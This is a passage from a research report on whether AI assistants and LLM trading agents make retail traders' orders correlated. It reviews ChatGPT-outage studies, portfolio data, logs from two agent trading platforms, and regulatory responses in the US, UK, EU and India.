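It is still unclear which of them an AI-written retail bot resembles. It uses the same raw material as the crowd, and a textbook RSI rule is much closer to what people discuss on StockTwits than to a trained neural network. But the posts often describe patterns that people judge by eye, such as price levels where a stock is supposed to stop falling, while a bot applies one rule consistently. And since RSI and crossover rules often give opposite signals, only some bots would take the same position as the bullish posters. The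 6.48% is a reason to be wary of popular chart reading in general, but it doesn't predict how any particular bot will perform.

StockTwits users turned to charts mainly when there was little news, and used them less after companies reported earnings or analysts published forecasts. Bots that trade only on prices don't make this adjustment, which is worrying because they apply the same rule even after major news, such as a company losing its biggest customer.

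### One strategy in many accounts

Copy trading is the closest precedent for many small accounts running the same strategy. Platforms such as eToro and ZuluTrade publish their members' past returns and let anyone copy a member's trades automatically. If 5,000 people copy the same trader, one decision produces 5,001 orders on the same side at nearly the same time. The correlation between these accounts' copied trades is close to 1, so together they act like a single large account.

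Choosing whom to copy adds a separate danger. Suppose 1,000 traders with no skill each make ten even-odds bets. About one of them will win all ten. If some bet a tenth of their money each time and others bet half, the traders at the top of the ranking will be both lucky and reckless, and newcomers see them first.

Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer tested how copy trading affects followers in *Copy Trading* (2018), using an experimental asset market. Participants who saw how successful others had been took significantly more risk than those who did not, and participants who could also copy others directly took more risk still. The version published in 2020 concludes that copying leads to excessive risk taking. Because the experiment measured individual behaviour in a laboratory, it gives little evidence of how far a crowd of copiers would move a real price.

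An AI assistant that tests 130 settings for a trading rule and keeps the most profitable one is roughly like a copy-trading leaderboard, in that both show last year's winner without the losers. The assistant's user may be more confident, though, because the winner looks like their own tested idea rather than a stranger's lucky streak.

Ready-made bots could already lead retail traders to take similar positions before AI chatbots wrote trading code. Sellers have long offered currency and crypto trading programs that run on default settings, and buyers who keep those settings and trade the same currency pair send much the same orders. But a seller knows how many copies it has sold, and a copy-trading platform knows exactly how many accounts follow each leader, so either could cap the number. A company whose chatbot writes thirty-line trading programs has no such count, because the code runs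 elsewhere.

The best evidence that a single source of advice can move a market comes from pensions. Barber and colleagues cite research by Da, Larrain, Sialm and Tessada on Chilean savers, many of whom followed one advisory firm's recommendations about which pension funds to hold. These small savers did not intend to trade as a group, but they moved their money between funds together, and the flows affected market returns. AI advice differs because an assistant answers each user separately and with some variation, whereas the firm gave everyone the same recommendation at the same time.

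### Crowds with and without messages

The crowd in GameStop grew because its members could see what the others were doing. Posts persuaded people to buy, their purchases helped to raise the price, and the rise gave people more to post about. Barber and colleagues found signs of this kind of persistence on Robinhood, where a stock with a herding episode was about 10 percentage points more likely to have another the next day.

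Suppose 100 people buy a stock and post about it, and each purchase attracts another 0.8 purchases on average. The next rounds bring 80 buyers, then 64, then 51, and the total approaches 500. The first three rounds, including the original 100 buyers, make up fewer than half of that total. If 500 people instead run the same bot on the same stock, they all buy at the next opening auction, and their purchases attract no others. The total is the same, but other traders have days to notice the first crowd while it is still growing and no time to notice the second before it buys.

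In January 2021, anyone could read the forums, count the posts and guess what would happen next. Short sellers do respond to such crowds, and Barber and colleagues found a marked increase in short selling around Robinhood's herding episodes. By contrast, users of the same AI assistant may not have posted anything, followed anyone or seen a list of stocks, so 500 of their orders would look to an outsider like separate decisions that happened to coincide.

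People on a forum can all pick the same obscure company, so even a crowd with little money can move its price. Users of an AI assistant don't see a shared message pointing them to one company, so they would probably spread across stocks they already own or choose the assistant's usual examples, which are large companies whose prices barely respond to retail orders. Barber and colleagues found no losses after herding in companies of that size. Crowding into a small company is more likely when people ask for "a small stock that could double", because the assistant may name the same one to many of them.

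## Evidence from retail traders who already use AI

A few recent studies cover real people trading with AI help, which neither the experiments with language models nor the records from Robinhood and GameStop do. Their data come from ChatGPT outages, order flow before and after ChatGPT's launch, portfolios linked to their owners' chats, and the logs of two fleets of trading agents. Except for the agent logs, all of this evidence is about people who asked a chatbot for advice and then made their own trades.

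### Trading while ChatGPT was down

If many retail traders rely on ChatGPT, their trading should change when it stops working. Xiaoxue He (2026), in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, tested this using 21 full outages during US stock-market hours in 2023 and 2024, much as other researchers used failures of Robinhood's app. The outages took up between 16 minutes and a whole day of trading. OpenAI's incident reports list causes for 11 of them, such as a software bug or a power failure at a data centre, and none of these causes was related to share prices.

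The study compares each stock in every five-minute interval of an outage with the same five minutes on the previous five trading days. On 20 March 2023, for example, ChatGPT failed at 12:41 p.m. and stayed down until after the market closed. The study compares those hours with the same hours on 13 to 17 March, excluding 15 March, when ChatGPT had also failed. The final sample has 1.56 million observations of 2,340 stocks that retail investors trade actively.

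Public trading records don't label retail trades, so Xiaoxue He inferred them from prices. US brokers often send retail customers' orders to trading firms, which fill them off-exchange at prices a fraction of a cent better than the public price. An off-exchange trade at $20.118 therefore looks like a retail purchase, and one at $20.122 looks like a retail sale.

The t-value in the table is the estimated change divided by its standard error. By convention, a t-value above about 2 or below about -2 counts as statistically significant.

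| Measure | Change during outages | t-value |
|---|---|---|
| Retail trading volume | −5.6% | −2.30 |
| Number of retail trades | −6.3% | −2.40 |
| Imbalance between retail buys and sells (average 29.4%) | +0.5 points | 1.36 |
| Variation in stock returns explained by the main common factor | 17.0% to 11.4% | −3.09 |
| Variation in retail order imbalance explained by its main common factor | 3.2% to 3.0% | −0.73 |
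| Volatility within five-minute intervals | −9.0% | −2.18 |
| Effective spread (a measure of trading costs) | −4.4% | −2.17 |

The main common factor is the pattern of joint movement that explains the most variation across stocks. When it explains less of that variation, stocks are moving more independently. Xiaoxue He concludes that ChatGPT acts as a "belief homogenizer", giving its users similar views and so making their trades, and share prices, move together.

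### Herding, or just fewer trades?

The fall in trading during outages is good evidence that people were using ChatGPT to trade, though it is uncertain how much of the fall the outages caused. Xiaoxue He repeated the calculation as if each outage had happened a day earlier. On those days, volume fell a little under half as much as in the real outages, and the number of trades fell a little over half as much. Neither of these smaller falls is statistically significant, but ordinary variation between days could explain part of the drop during the real outages.

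A simpler explanation than shared beliefs for the fall in volatility is that retail trading moves prices, so prices may move less whenever some retail traders stop. Volatility also fell and liquidity improved when Robinhood's app was down, even though no shared AI model was involved.

Xiaoxue He finds that the part of volatility shared by the whole market fell by 27.5% during the outages and the part specific to each company by only 12.1%, whereas a loss of unrelated retail orders should mostly reduce the company-specific part. But 27.5% is a very large effect for a 5.6% drop in retail volume, since retail volume is only a fraction of all trading. All stocks share the same market movement at any given moment, so the 1.56 million observations contain only 21 outages' worth of information about it. The statistical test allows for this, but a few unusually calm afternoons could still strongly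 influence the result.

The weaker common factor in returns probably reflects the same fall in volatility. Variance is volatility squared, so a 27.5% fall in market volatility cuts the market's part of the variance by 47%, and a 12.1% fall in company-level volatility cuts the company-level part by 23%. If the market's part was 17.0% of the total beforehand, these cuts alone would shrink it to about 12.2%, close to the 11.4% in the table. A quiet market would produce both results regardless of what the traders believed.

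The more direct measures of retail orders show much less. If ChatGPT made traders trade in the same direction, orders should have become more balanced during outages. They became slightly less balanced, and the change was not significant. The main common factor in retail orders hardly changed across the market, but within industries its share of the variation fell from 2.5% to 1.5%. Net orders also swung more from one interval to the next during outages, which Xiaoxue He attributes to renewed disagreement. But the increase was only about 1%, and the balance of orders swings more by chance when there are fewer trades.

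The study uses later price changes as evidence that the shared trading was mistaken. When retail traders were mostly selling a stock, its price tended to fall over the next few minutes but to be higher three to five days later, as if they had oversold it. This pattern weakened during ChatGPT outages, though most of those differences are significant only at the 10% level. However, the results for purchases at one horizon suggest that the chatbot was helping buyers. In He's June 2026 slides, stocks that retail traders bought during outages did worse over the next three days than stocks they bought while ChatGPT was working (t = −2.79).

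Retail traders normally lean slightly towards buying stocks that have dropped overnight, which helps to steady prices. This tendency was several times stronger during ChatGPT outages, which is the most interesting result for market stability. ChatGPT may discourage its users from buying dips. Alternatively, the people who rely on it may already be less inclined to buy dips, so their absence during outages leaves a group that buys more of them. Account records could settle this, but the study has none, and it also lacks users' prompts and ChatGPT's answers.

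Some users presumably switched to Gemini or Claude when ChatGPT failed, so Xiaoxue He argues that the true effect of AI must be larger than the estimates. Her argument would hold if the estimates measured only the loss of AI, but it doesn't account for outages that happened to fall on calm days.

### Order flow since ChatGPT's launch

Outages last hours, so they can't show slow changes in how people trade. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and Synchronized Trading* (J. Wang, 2026) covers a longer period. According to Zhang's summary, orders for shares in firms with hard-to-read reports became more one-sided after ChatGPT's public launch, which is consistent with people making the same errors because they rely on the same models. These firms are a plausible place to find the effect, since ordinary investors have few other ways to interpret a difficult report. Similarly, the outages'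 effects on price reversals were weaker for companies with more recent news.

However, ChatGPT became available almost everywhere at once in November 2022, when interest rates were rising, and a boom in AI shares followed within months, so its effects are hard to separate from theirs. Comparing hard-to-read firms with others removes changes that affected all companies equally, but not those that affected complicated businesses more. One-sided orders also don't prove that investors made a mistake, because investors who all understand bad news correctly will all sell.

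*Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* presents a model in which AI makes each trader's orders better informed but also makes traders' errors more alike. As a result, prices in the model become more accurate when adoption begins and less accurate once it has spread far enough.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a share's price is the average opinion of 20 traders. Without AI, each is typically wrong by $10, and their mistakes are unrelated. A trader who uses AI is typically wrong by only $5, made up of a $4 error of their own and a $3 error that all users share. (Independent errors add as squares: 16 + 9 = 25.)

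| Traders using AI | Typical error in the price |
|---|---|
| None | $2.24 |
| 5 of 20 | $2.12 |
| 10 of 20 | $2.27 |
| All 20 | $3.13 |

Every user is twice as accurate as before, yet the price is worst when everybody uses AI, because the shared error doesn't cancel out.

The paper reports that prices seemed to absorb news more slowly during ChatGPT outages. It measures this with the variance ratio, which compares price swings over longer and shorter periods to see whether price changes tend to continue in the same direction. Companies more exposed to ChatGPT had larger gains in price efficiency after its launch, but the gains peaked after about 10.5 months, around October 2023. The later decline is consistent with shared errors, but its timing alone can't show that they caused it. Retail traders' profits also improved relative to those of institutions.

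These outage results are compatible with Xiaoxue He's, because a price that responds slowly to news can also have low volatility. The two sets of results differ mainly in whether they imply that the low volatility is good.

Other researchers also see convergence as an improvement. *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (Koziatek, 2025) describes research co-written by Xiumin Martin, an accounting professor at Washington University in St. Louis. The research found that retail trading has become more like institutional trading since ChatGPT's release, particularly around companies' quarterly earnings calls. Institutions already had tools to analyse those calls quickly. If retail traders now trade like institutions because they understand the calls better, their orders will be more alike and prices may be more accurate.

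The effects of AI also seem to depend on the setting. Peng and co-authors studied AI-written content from 2022 to 2024 on Seeking Alpha, an investment site with editors, and on the Reddit forum r/WallStreetBets. On Seeking Alpha, AI content was associated with better price discovery. On r/WallStreetBets, users turned to AI when retail buying was already high, and their posts amplified trading that had little to do with company news. In a newer version of the paper, Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues report that trading volume and volatility rose after users adopted AI. Since users adopted it during buying surges, some of that increase might have happened anyway.

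One study of chat records includes the AI's answers. HEC Paris describes it as covering more than 1.7 million stock-related queries to one of China's largest AI platforms. According to Xiaoxue He's account of the research, the average tone of the answers about a stock was correlated with its unusual returns that day. The answers may have moved investors, or the day's news may have influenced both the answers and the price.

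### When everyone's advice is to buy an index fund

*Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Valerie Baldinger, 2026) uses account data, which the outage studies lack. The data come from Mezzi, a US wealth-management platform that added an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. Mezzi's records connect each investor's prompts and the AI's answers to later trades and holdings. According to *Your Portfolio on AI* (Gupta, 2026), they cover accounts that the investor has linked from several institutions, including retirement accounts. Gupta chairs Baldinger's thesis committee, so this description is not independent.

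Sound advice from AI might have led these investors to spread their money more widely, while easier research might have tempted them to pick more individual stocks. Flattering answers might have left their decisions unchanged.

Investors started using the assistant at different times, so Baldinger could compare those who had started with similar investors who hadn't. Suppose one group starts in March and raises its share of index funds from 40% to 50% by autumn, while similar investors who haven't started go from 40% to 42.4%. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, or 7.6 points. Baldinger's actual estimate of the shift towards index funds relative to individual stocks was also 7.6 points.

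Portfolios became better diversified as a result. Baldinger measures this with "return loss", the expected return an investor gives up by holding a poorly diversified portfolio at a given level of risk. Suppose the market is expected to earn 6% a year more than cash, with volatility of 16%. An investor with a few technology stocks has the same expected return but volatility of 24%. By borrowing to hold one and a half times as much of the market, the investor could have expected 9% above cash at that same 24% volatility. The return loss is 3 percentage points.

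Using the assistant reduced return loss by an average of 0.43 percentage points, worth about $43 a year on a $10,000 portfolio. The reduction was 1.01 points among investors who had been less diversified. These are expected gains based on a model of future returns, so actual results could differ.

The study's main weakness is that people chose when to start using the assistant. An investor who had already decided to buy an index fund may have opened the chat for help and then bought it. Mezzi's customers may also be more interested in long-term planning than people who want a bot to trade small stocks. Mezzi supplied the data, and Baldinger worked there as an unpaid contractor with no financial interest in the company.

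Even-Tov, Lourie and Nekrasov, in a study cited by Xiaoxue He, found that Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT increased the correlation across investors' holdings and made their portfolios more volatile. This suggests that losing access to the chatbot left investors less diversified.

Index funds make investors' holdings more alike, but they spread each order over hundreds of companies in proportion to their market value. Suppose 20,000 people each put $5,000 into a fund that covers companies worth $50 trillion in total. The fund receives $100 million, and a company worth $5 billion gets $10,000 of it. If the same people put that $100 million into one stock that trades $50 million a day, their orders would equal two days of trading.

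A fund is also easier to sell. An individual stock can lose most of its value after one piece of bad news, while a fund's price depends on the whole market, and many other investors trade it every day. Someone who holds it for retirement without borrowed money has no lender who can force a sale. The remaining danger is selling at a bad time. If an assistant told millions of users to get out of stocks in the same week, they would all sell together, as Chilean pension savers did on a smaller scale when they followed one adviser's recommendations.

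### Thousands of agents and twelve tokens

The clearest record of AI users buying the same thing comes from trading agents. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) report on two platforms run by their own company, DX Research Group (DXRG). The earlier one, DX Terminal Pro, was a 21-day contest in February and March 2026. Users put real cryptocurrency into 3,505 accounts, each with its own agent, and every agent ran on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B model. About every five minutes, an agent could buy, sell or do nothing in a market of 12 memecoins, tokens that trade on popularity and have no business behind them.

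On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts (45%) bought a token called FEET within one hour. Purchases peaked at 441 in a minute. Portfolios also became more alike over the contest. The average overlap between two accounts, measured as the number of tokens both held divided by the number at least one held, rose from 0.304 to 0.473. The median account ended with about half of its starting value, and 16.2% of accounts made a profit.

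However, the agents did not all trade in the same direction. Barton and colleagues found that 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute windows that included both purchases and sales. This is a weak test of balance if a single sale is enough to make a window two-sided. The agents made about 300,000 trades in 21 days, or roughly 50 per window, so a window with 49 purchases and one sale could qualify. Still, there were nearly always some agents selling while others bought, which wouldn't happen if they all followed one signal in the same way.

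The shared model is only one possible cause of the FEET rush, and the contest doesn't isolate its effect because every account used the same model. The organisers also periodically eliminated the weakest token, which gave every agent a reason to avoid losing tokens and buy winning ones. Human traders would have had the same incentive.

With only 12 tokens, some overlap is also inevitable. Two accounts each holding six of the 12 at random would overlap by about a third. If the organisers had removed three tokens and both accounts still held six, chance alone would raise the overlap to about a half. The researchers measured a similar rise, so the growing similarity may have little to do with the agents' judgement. By contrast, users of a stockbroker's agent can choose from thousands of companies.

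But elimination and a short menu don't explain why so many accounts bought FEET in the same hour. A likely explanation is that every agent saw the same price rise and had nearly identical instructions from the platform. Testing this would have required accounts that used different models, or some agents that saw the price a little later.

### What the agent sees on its screen

DXRG's later platform, DXAP, gives better evidence about the interface. From June to August 2026, about 100 agents at a time traded perpetual futures on around 100 assets at live prices. Most used a different Qwen model. Users wrote their own strategies and set sliders for traits such as risk and trading frequency.

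Each agent also saw a list of nine assets: the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most heavily traded. The agents opened 46.5% of their new positions in assets on the list, compared with the 8.9% expected if they had picked from the available assets at random. The preference appeared in every type of strategy.

Agents might have bought those assets simply because large price moves attract traders. To separate this from the effect of the list, Barton and colleagues compared the third-biggest gainer, which appeared on the list, with the fourth-biggest, which didn't. Market conditions for the two were nearly identical, yet agents chose the third 1.75 times as often (uncertainty range 1.49 to 2.06). Barber and colleagues similarly compared stocks just above and below the size limit for Robinhood's "Top Mover" list.

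Suppose two agents open positions at the same moment, and each has a 46.5% chance of choosing one of the nine displayed assets, with even odds among those nine and among the other 91. By a rough calculation, they would pick the same asset 2.7% of the time, compared with 1% if they chose evenly from all 100. An app that feeds every customer's agent the same list of movers would push the agents towards the same assets, even if their owners had written quite different strategies or used different companies' models.

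The wording of news has a similar influence in simulated markets. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) simulated trading by five agents from each of three model families and changed only how a company announcement was presented. When they added one favourable and one unfavourable comment to the same facts, agents from every family traded less on average, and the mix of families that traded changed. Net orders were also lower in all twelve comparisons, because the families mostly reacted in the same direction.

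In an earlier round, though, one announcement about a company's financing changed which families traded but had little effect on net orders, because their reactions offset each other. Whether a broker's choice of news summary makes a mixed crowd more alike could therefore depend on the story. The simulated agents didn't trade real money, and the experiment doesn't explain why the comments had this effect.

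### Settings, instructions and choice of model

On DXAP, the risk slider affected how much an agent borrowed more than market conditions did. The typical agent used 5:1 leverage whether its asset was calm or volatile. Two owners with the same slider setting would therefore be similarly close to a forced sale, even if their written strategies had little in common.

Forced sales were concentrated among agents that followed momentum and had the highest setting for trading frequency. These agents held only about 11% of all positions but accounted for 62% of the 205 that the platform liquidated. Momentum agents with lower frequency settings had no liquidations in 411 positions.

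Whether owners' written instructions make trades more varied depends on the platform. In DX Terminal Pro, the sliders limited what written instructions could change. In DXAP, written instructions often overrode the frequency slider, and agents mostly used the leverage their owners named. If a platform gives settings priority over written instructions and most users keep the defaults, even carefully worded strategies may produce similar trades.

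The researchers also compared models by replaying 416 recorded trading situations. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and two versions of Qwen3.7 made decisions of almost the same quality but differed much more in consistency. When the researchers gave each model the same situation three times and required a trade, Claude changed its choice of asset or direction in 35% of cases and the Qwen models in about 90–95%.

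Consistency matters because many users of an app may ask the same model to judge the same situation. Many users of Claude would get the same answer, while Qwen's varied answers would spread users' orders across different assets. An owner might reasonably prefer the more consistent model because it is easier to test, but trades would be more correlated in a market full of such agents. Randomness doesn't always prevent correlated trades, since Qwen agents with only 12 tokens to choose from still bought together in the FEET rush.

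DXAP also compares its agents with ordinary retail traders, which DX Terminal Pro does not. Over four days in August, about 78% of the agents' new positions were bets on a rising price, compared with about 60% for a sample of retail traders on Hyperliquid, the exchange whose contracts the agents traded. At those rates, two randomly chosen agent positions would be on the same side 66% of the time, and two retail positions 52% of the time. Crypto prices tend to rise and fall together, so agents that bet on rising prices face similar risk even when they hold different assets.

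The agents also made money on a smaller share of completed trades, 41% against 50% for the retail sample. But the comparison covers only 353 trades by agents, and the retail sample came from the exchange's leaderboard, which may favour successful accounts. Some of the "retail traders" may also have used bots.

DXRG built both platforms and chose the measures. It also designs the software that surrounds the model, so it has an interest in showing that this software matters more than the model. However, Barton and colleagues report that their agents lost money, and they retracted three of their earlier findings. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* ranks records from exchanges, brokers and blockchains above an agent's own account of its behaviour. DX Terminal Pro does well by that standard because outsiders can check its trades on a public blockchain. DXAP depends mainly on DXRG's own records,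 and most of its accounts held pretend money. Trades with pretend money show what agents choose, but they couldn't have moved a price.

### Where AI-generated strategies would show up

None of these studies separates people who run code that an assistant wrote from other AI users. This may be partly because most people use AI for research instead, as Blankespoor, Croom and Grant found in *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information* (2024), a survey of 2,175 retail investors.

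The outage studies would miss such bots even if they were common. A bot on its owner's computer keeps trading when ChatGPT fails, so its trades would look like retail activity that doesn't depend on AI. Bots that use daily prices also tend to trade in the opening auction, and the method for identifying retail trades excludes trades made on an exchange, including those in the auction.

DXRG's results apply only partly to fixed code. A bot that watches one stock can't respond to a list of top gainers, although its owner may have picked the stock from such a list. The results on leverage apply more directly, since bots running the same code with the same borrowing would reach their forced-sale price at the same moment.

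An outage could still help identify these accounts. Traders who ask a chatbot for advice should trade less while it is down, agents that depend on the failed model should stop, and bots running finished code should continue. A broker that knows which accounts receive orders from software could compare the groups without reading anyone's prompts or code. It could then measure how closely the accounts in each group trade together and compare them with customers who trade by hand.

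## What regulators have said and what they can observe

Years before chatbots wrote trading code, regulators were warning that AI could make financial firms act alike. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among the largest economies, reported in 2017 that AI could steer firms toward the same view of risk and "amplify financial shocks", according to Valley News. Most later warnings also concern banks, hedge funds and other institutions, and hardly any are based on measurements of what AI users traded.

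### Warnings about firms and about their customers

Gary Gensler was a professor at MIT when he co-wrote *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (Gensler and Bailey, 2020), and he became chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) the following year. The paper considers retail customers and describes five ways that wide use of deep learning could make the financial system more fragile. According to Vereckey's summary, *This 2020 paper details SEC chair’s concerns about AI and finance*, one is shared data, since models built on the same datasets tend to make highly correlated predictions. Another is the user interface. If many firms used standardised chatbots to give investment advice, their clients could herd, possibly across a whole asset class.

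That is close to the weekend example at the start of this report, and it appeared two years before ChatGPT. But Gensler and Bailey argued by analogy with the few credit-rating agencies the industry relied on before the 2008 crisis, and they had no trades by chatbot users to examine.

While in office, Gensler (2023) repeated the warning in *Isaac Newton to AI*, saying that people might make similar decisions because they get the same signal from one base model, a large model on which other companies build their products. He added that the existing rules for checking models would not be enough, because they deal with risks at one firm at a time. In the market-depth example, each of the twenty buyers could have tested the rule carefully and still pushed the price up for the others. Cooley PubCo (2024) reported that by February 2024 Gensler was describing a market that depends on "a handful of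 base models upstream".

The speeches were mostly about the financial system as a whole. According to an article in Fortune (2023), herding had driven meme stocks, but retail investors are a small part of the market, and bad advice from AI could reach far more people.

The Institutional Investor opinion article *SEC's AI-Driven Market Risk Worries* objects that the real monoculture is among older quantitative models, which caused the losses of August 2007, and that deep neural networks differ from one another because they learn and adapt. This is a reasonable point about networks that each fund trains on its own data, but it applies much less to a single assistant with millions of users. Ross and colleagues also found that more capable language models traded more alike, even across companies.

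The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) both published reports on AI in 2024. When the IMF asked people in the industry about the risks of generative AI in capital markets, they named herding and market concentration most often, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025). These answers are opinions, and the respondents may have been repeating regulators' concerns. The FSB noted that AI could also make markets less correlated by letting investment managers offer clients more customised portfolios.

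The Bank of England's April 2025 report gives the fullest account of how the harm would occur. Firms might rely on a few vendors' models or on the same data, or their separate designs might converge. They would then hold similar positions, and under stress those with borrowed money would have to sell at the same time. According to the Bank's evidence, this had not happened yet. In its 2024 survey of financial firms, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making but only 2% were fully autonomous. Trading firms told the Bank that they mostly develop their models in-house and keep a person involved. The report doesn't discuss individuals who run their own bots.

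In December 2025, the advisory scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches for threats to the whole financial system, listed the uniformity of models among the features of AI that could amplify systemic risk. The committee also reasoned from how the technology works.

In April 2026 the Bank of England still saw no systemic use of advanced AI, but said the risks could grow quickly. Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, set out this view in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), a letter to a parliamentary committee that had accused the Bank of a "wait and see" approach. The Bank was working with other countries' authorities on simulations to find out when AI trading agents herd, and whether changing the agents' objectives would reduce herding. The letter also mentions FSB work in 2026 on sound practices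 for AI at financial institutions.

Three months later, Breeden told a European Central Bank conference, "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents." Seers, who reported the remark in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, described it as a possible shift after years in which the Bank had insisted that existing rules were sufficient. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, discussed payments and cyber risk as well as markets, so trading by agents was one concern among several.

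The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) supervises the US brokers where retail traders hold their accounts, but its guidance is mainly about AI that the brokers use themselves. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a January 2026 post about AI agents, states that it creates no new requirements. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), FINRA's oversight report for 2027, published on 7 December 2026, suggested that firms give agents narrow access, keep them out of trading systems, log their activity in detail and settle who can shut them down. A broker could follow that advice for its own agents and still have thousands of customers' agents placing orders through it.

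### A letter without a public answer

The most direct official attention to retail traders' agents came from Congress. On 23 June 2026, a month after Robinhood opened its agentic accounts, a group of House Democrats led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman sent 13 questions to Paul Atkins, Gensler's successor as SEC chair. Their letter (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026) warns that agents trained on similar data, or reacting similarly to market signals, may produce correlated trades, but it cites no measurements. The lawmakers ask whether the SEC has evaluated this risk (question 11) and whether it has required or recommended safeguards such as position limits, order-size limits, trade approvals and transaction logs (question 5).

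The lawmakers asked the SEC for answers by 31 July. The blog post *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) found no public reply by 13 August, and none seems to have appeared since. The SEC may have answered privately, and members of the minority party can't compel it to reply.

In May, Atkins had already acknowledged in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* that errors in widely adopted tools could spread at an alarming speed. He also said that the SEC would not dictate which models firms use and that firms remain responsible for the tools they deploy. As the blog points out, that principle is hard to apply to a connected agent. The broker provides the account, an AI company provides the model, and the customer links the two. Robinhood treats the agent as the customer's own tool, and the SEC has not publicly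 said whether it agrees.

The letter also urges the SEC to return to a rule on "predictive data analytics" that it proposed in July 2023. The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee voted in March 2024 to recommend changes to the proposed rule (SIFMA, *Investor Advisory Committee Meeting*, 2024), and the SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

Its loss matters less for correlated trading than the letter might suggest. The proposal would have required brokers and investment advisers to remove or neutralise conflicts of interest, such as an app that nudges customers to trade more because the broker earns money from each trade. Two thousand copies of a bot that buys when the RSI falls below 30 can place the same trades without any conflict of interest. A general-purpose chatbot that writes code would probably have fallen outside the rule anyway, because it is neither a broker nor an investment adviser.

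### What order records show

US brokers and exchanges report orders in shares and options to a central database called the Consolidated Audit Trail. It covers each order from when a customer places it until it executes or is cancelled, and links it to an account. The SEC could use it to establish that 13,200 of 20,000 accounts bought the same stock in the same opening auction, even if they used a dozen different brokers. But the database has no field for who wrote the code, and an order looks much the same whether it came from a textbook bot, someone who acted on a chatbot's advice or someone who read the tip on a forum.

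Brokers and AI companies hold other parts of the picture:

| Who | What they can see | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator with the audit trail | Accounts, times, sizes and direction of orders across all brokers | Code, prompts and the assistant used |
| Broker | Its own customers' orders, whether software sent them, and which outside agent a customer connected | Other brokers' customers, and code on a customer's own computer |
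| AI company | Prompts, the code its assistant wrote, and its model's replies to trading agents | Whether anyone ran the code, and what rival assistants wrote |

Trading agents that connect through a broker's official interface are the easiest to identify. Robinhood keeps them in separate accounts, so it could label every order from those accounts as coming from an agent and add the name of the connected platform. But the platform's name may not show a supervisor which model chose the trade. Cursor, one of the platforms Robinhood lists, is a coding tool that offers models from several companies.

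Finished code is harder to trace. A broker can tell that an order arrived through a software connection, but not whether the program is ten years old, bought from a vendor or written last week by a chatbot. Asking the owner would help only if the owner remembers and answers truthfully, and many programs are written partly by a chatbot and partly by the owner. Comparing the programs' code would not settle the matter either, because differently written rules can produce identical trades.

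Supervisors could look for trades that follow a common rule instead of trying to identify who or what wrote the code. Suppose a share's RSI has just fallen to 30.5 on some days and to 29.5 on others. Little else about the share differs, but a bot following the textbook rule buys only when the RSI is below 30. If the audit trail shows an average of 5,000 retail buyers at the next opening after a reading of 30.5 and 5,600 after 29.5, about 600 of the 5,600 are probably following the rule. Ordinary news could shift the count by that much on any one day, so the comparison would need hundreds of such days across many stocks. Barber and colleagues applied the same logic to Robinhood's list.

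The same calculation on records from before November 2022 would show how many people followed the rule before ChatGPT. An increase since then would not prove that AI assistants caused it, but no increase would be strong evidence that AI had added little to this crowd. No regulator seems to have published such a test. The test would also miss crypto, which the audit trail doesn't cover, although some crypto exchanges record their trades on a blockchain that anyone can study.

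The Bank of England's plans for monitoring AI in markets would not fill this gap. They list the Bank's survey of firms, conversations with market participants, market data on volatility and positions, and outside research. The survey goes to financial firms, so it misses retail traders who run their own bots.

### India's register of trading algorithms

India has gone furthest in labelling orders from retail traders' programs. A Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) circular of 4 February 2025, *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading*, requires every order that a program sends to carry an identifier issued by the exchange. The exchange can then trace the order and, if necessary, block all orders with that identifier. Brokers are responsible for the programs that trade through them.

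Companies that sell strategies must register each one with the exchange through a broker. SEBI distinguishes "white box" strategies, whose logic the customer can see and reproduce, from "black box" strategies, whose logic the seller hides. Sellers of black-box strategies must also be licensed as research analysts and keep a research report on each strategy.

People who write their own code face lighter rules. They must register a program only if it sends more than 10 orders per second, a limit set by the exchanges. A registered program may also trade for the owner's spouse, dependent children and dependent parents, but not for friends or paying customers. SEBI postponed the start from August to October 2025 and then phased the rules in, applying the full framework to all brokers from 1 April 2026.

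AI-written strategies would rarely come near the threshold. A thirty-line bot making 20 to 40 trades a year could run for decades without sending as many orders as the threshold allows in two minutes. Its orders carry a generic identifier, so the exchange can see that software sent them but not which trading rule the software followed.

The label therefore works best for the groups of traders that are already easiest to count. If 2,000 people subscribe to one registered strategy, their orders share an identifier, and the exchange can add them up or stop them together. If 2,000 people get the same RSI bot from a chatbot, the exchange sees 2,000 accounts with the generic tag, among everyone else who trades slowly through software. Registering every self-written program wouldn't fully solve this, because two owners could register identical code separately and receive different identifiers.

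SEBI designed the framework mainly to protect customers from unregulated sellers and to make someone accountable for each order, but the generic tag could also help monitor correlation. An exchange could add up the purchases and sales of all generic-tag orders in each stock every day and see whether they usually cancel out or fall mostly on one side. From those totals it could estimate an effective number of independent traders among people who run their own code. US supervisors can't do this with the records they now have.

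### Limits, switches and pauses

The available measures act on different links of the chain from prompt to forced sale, and different institutions would have to apply them.

| Measure | Link it acts on | Who would apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing what different models write and decide | Prompt to code or trade | AI companies, brokers, supervisors |
| Labelling orders by agent, model or program | Code to orders, for observation only | Brokers and exchanges |
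| Order-size and speed limits | Code to orders | Brokers and exchanges |
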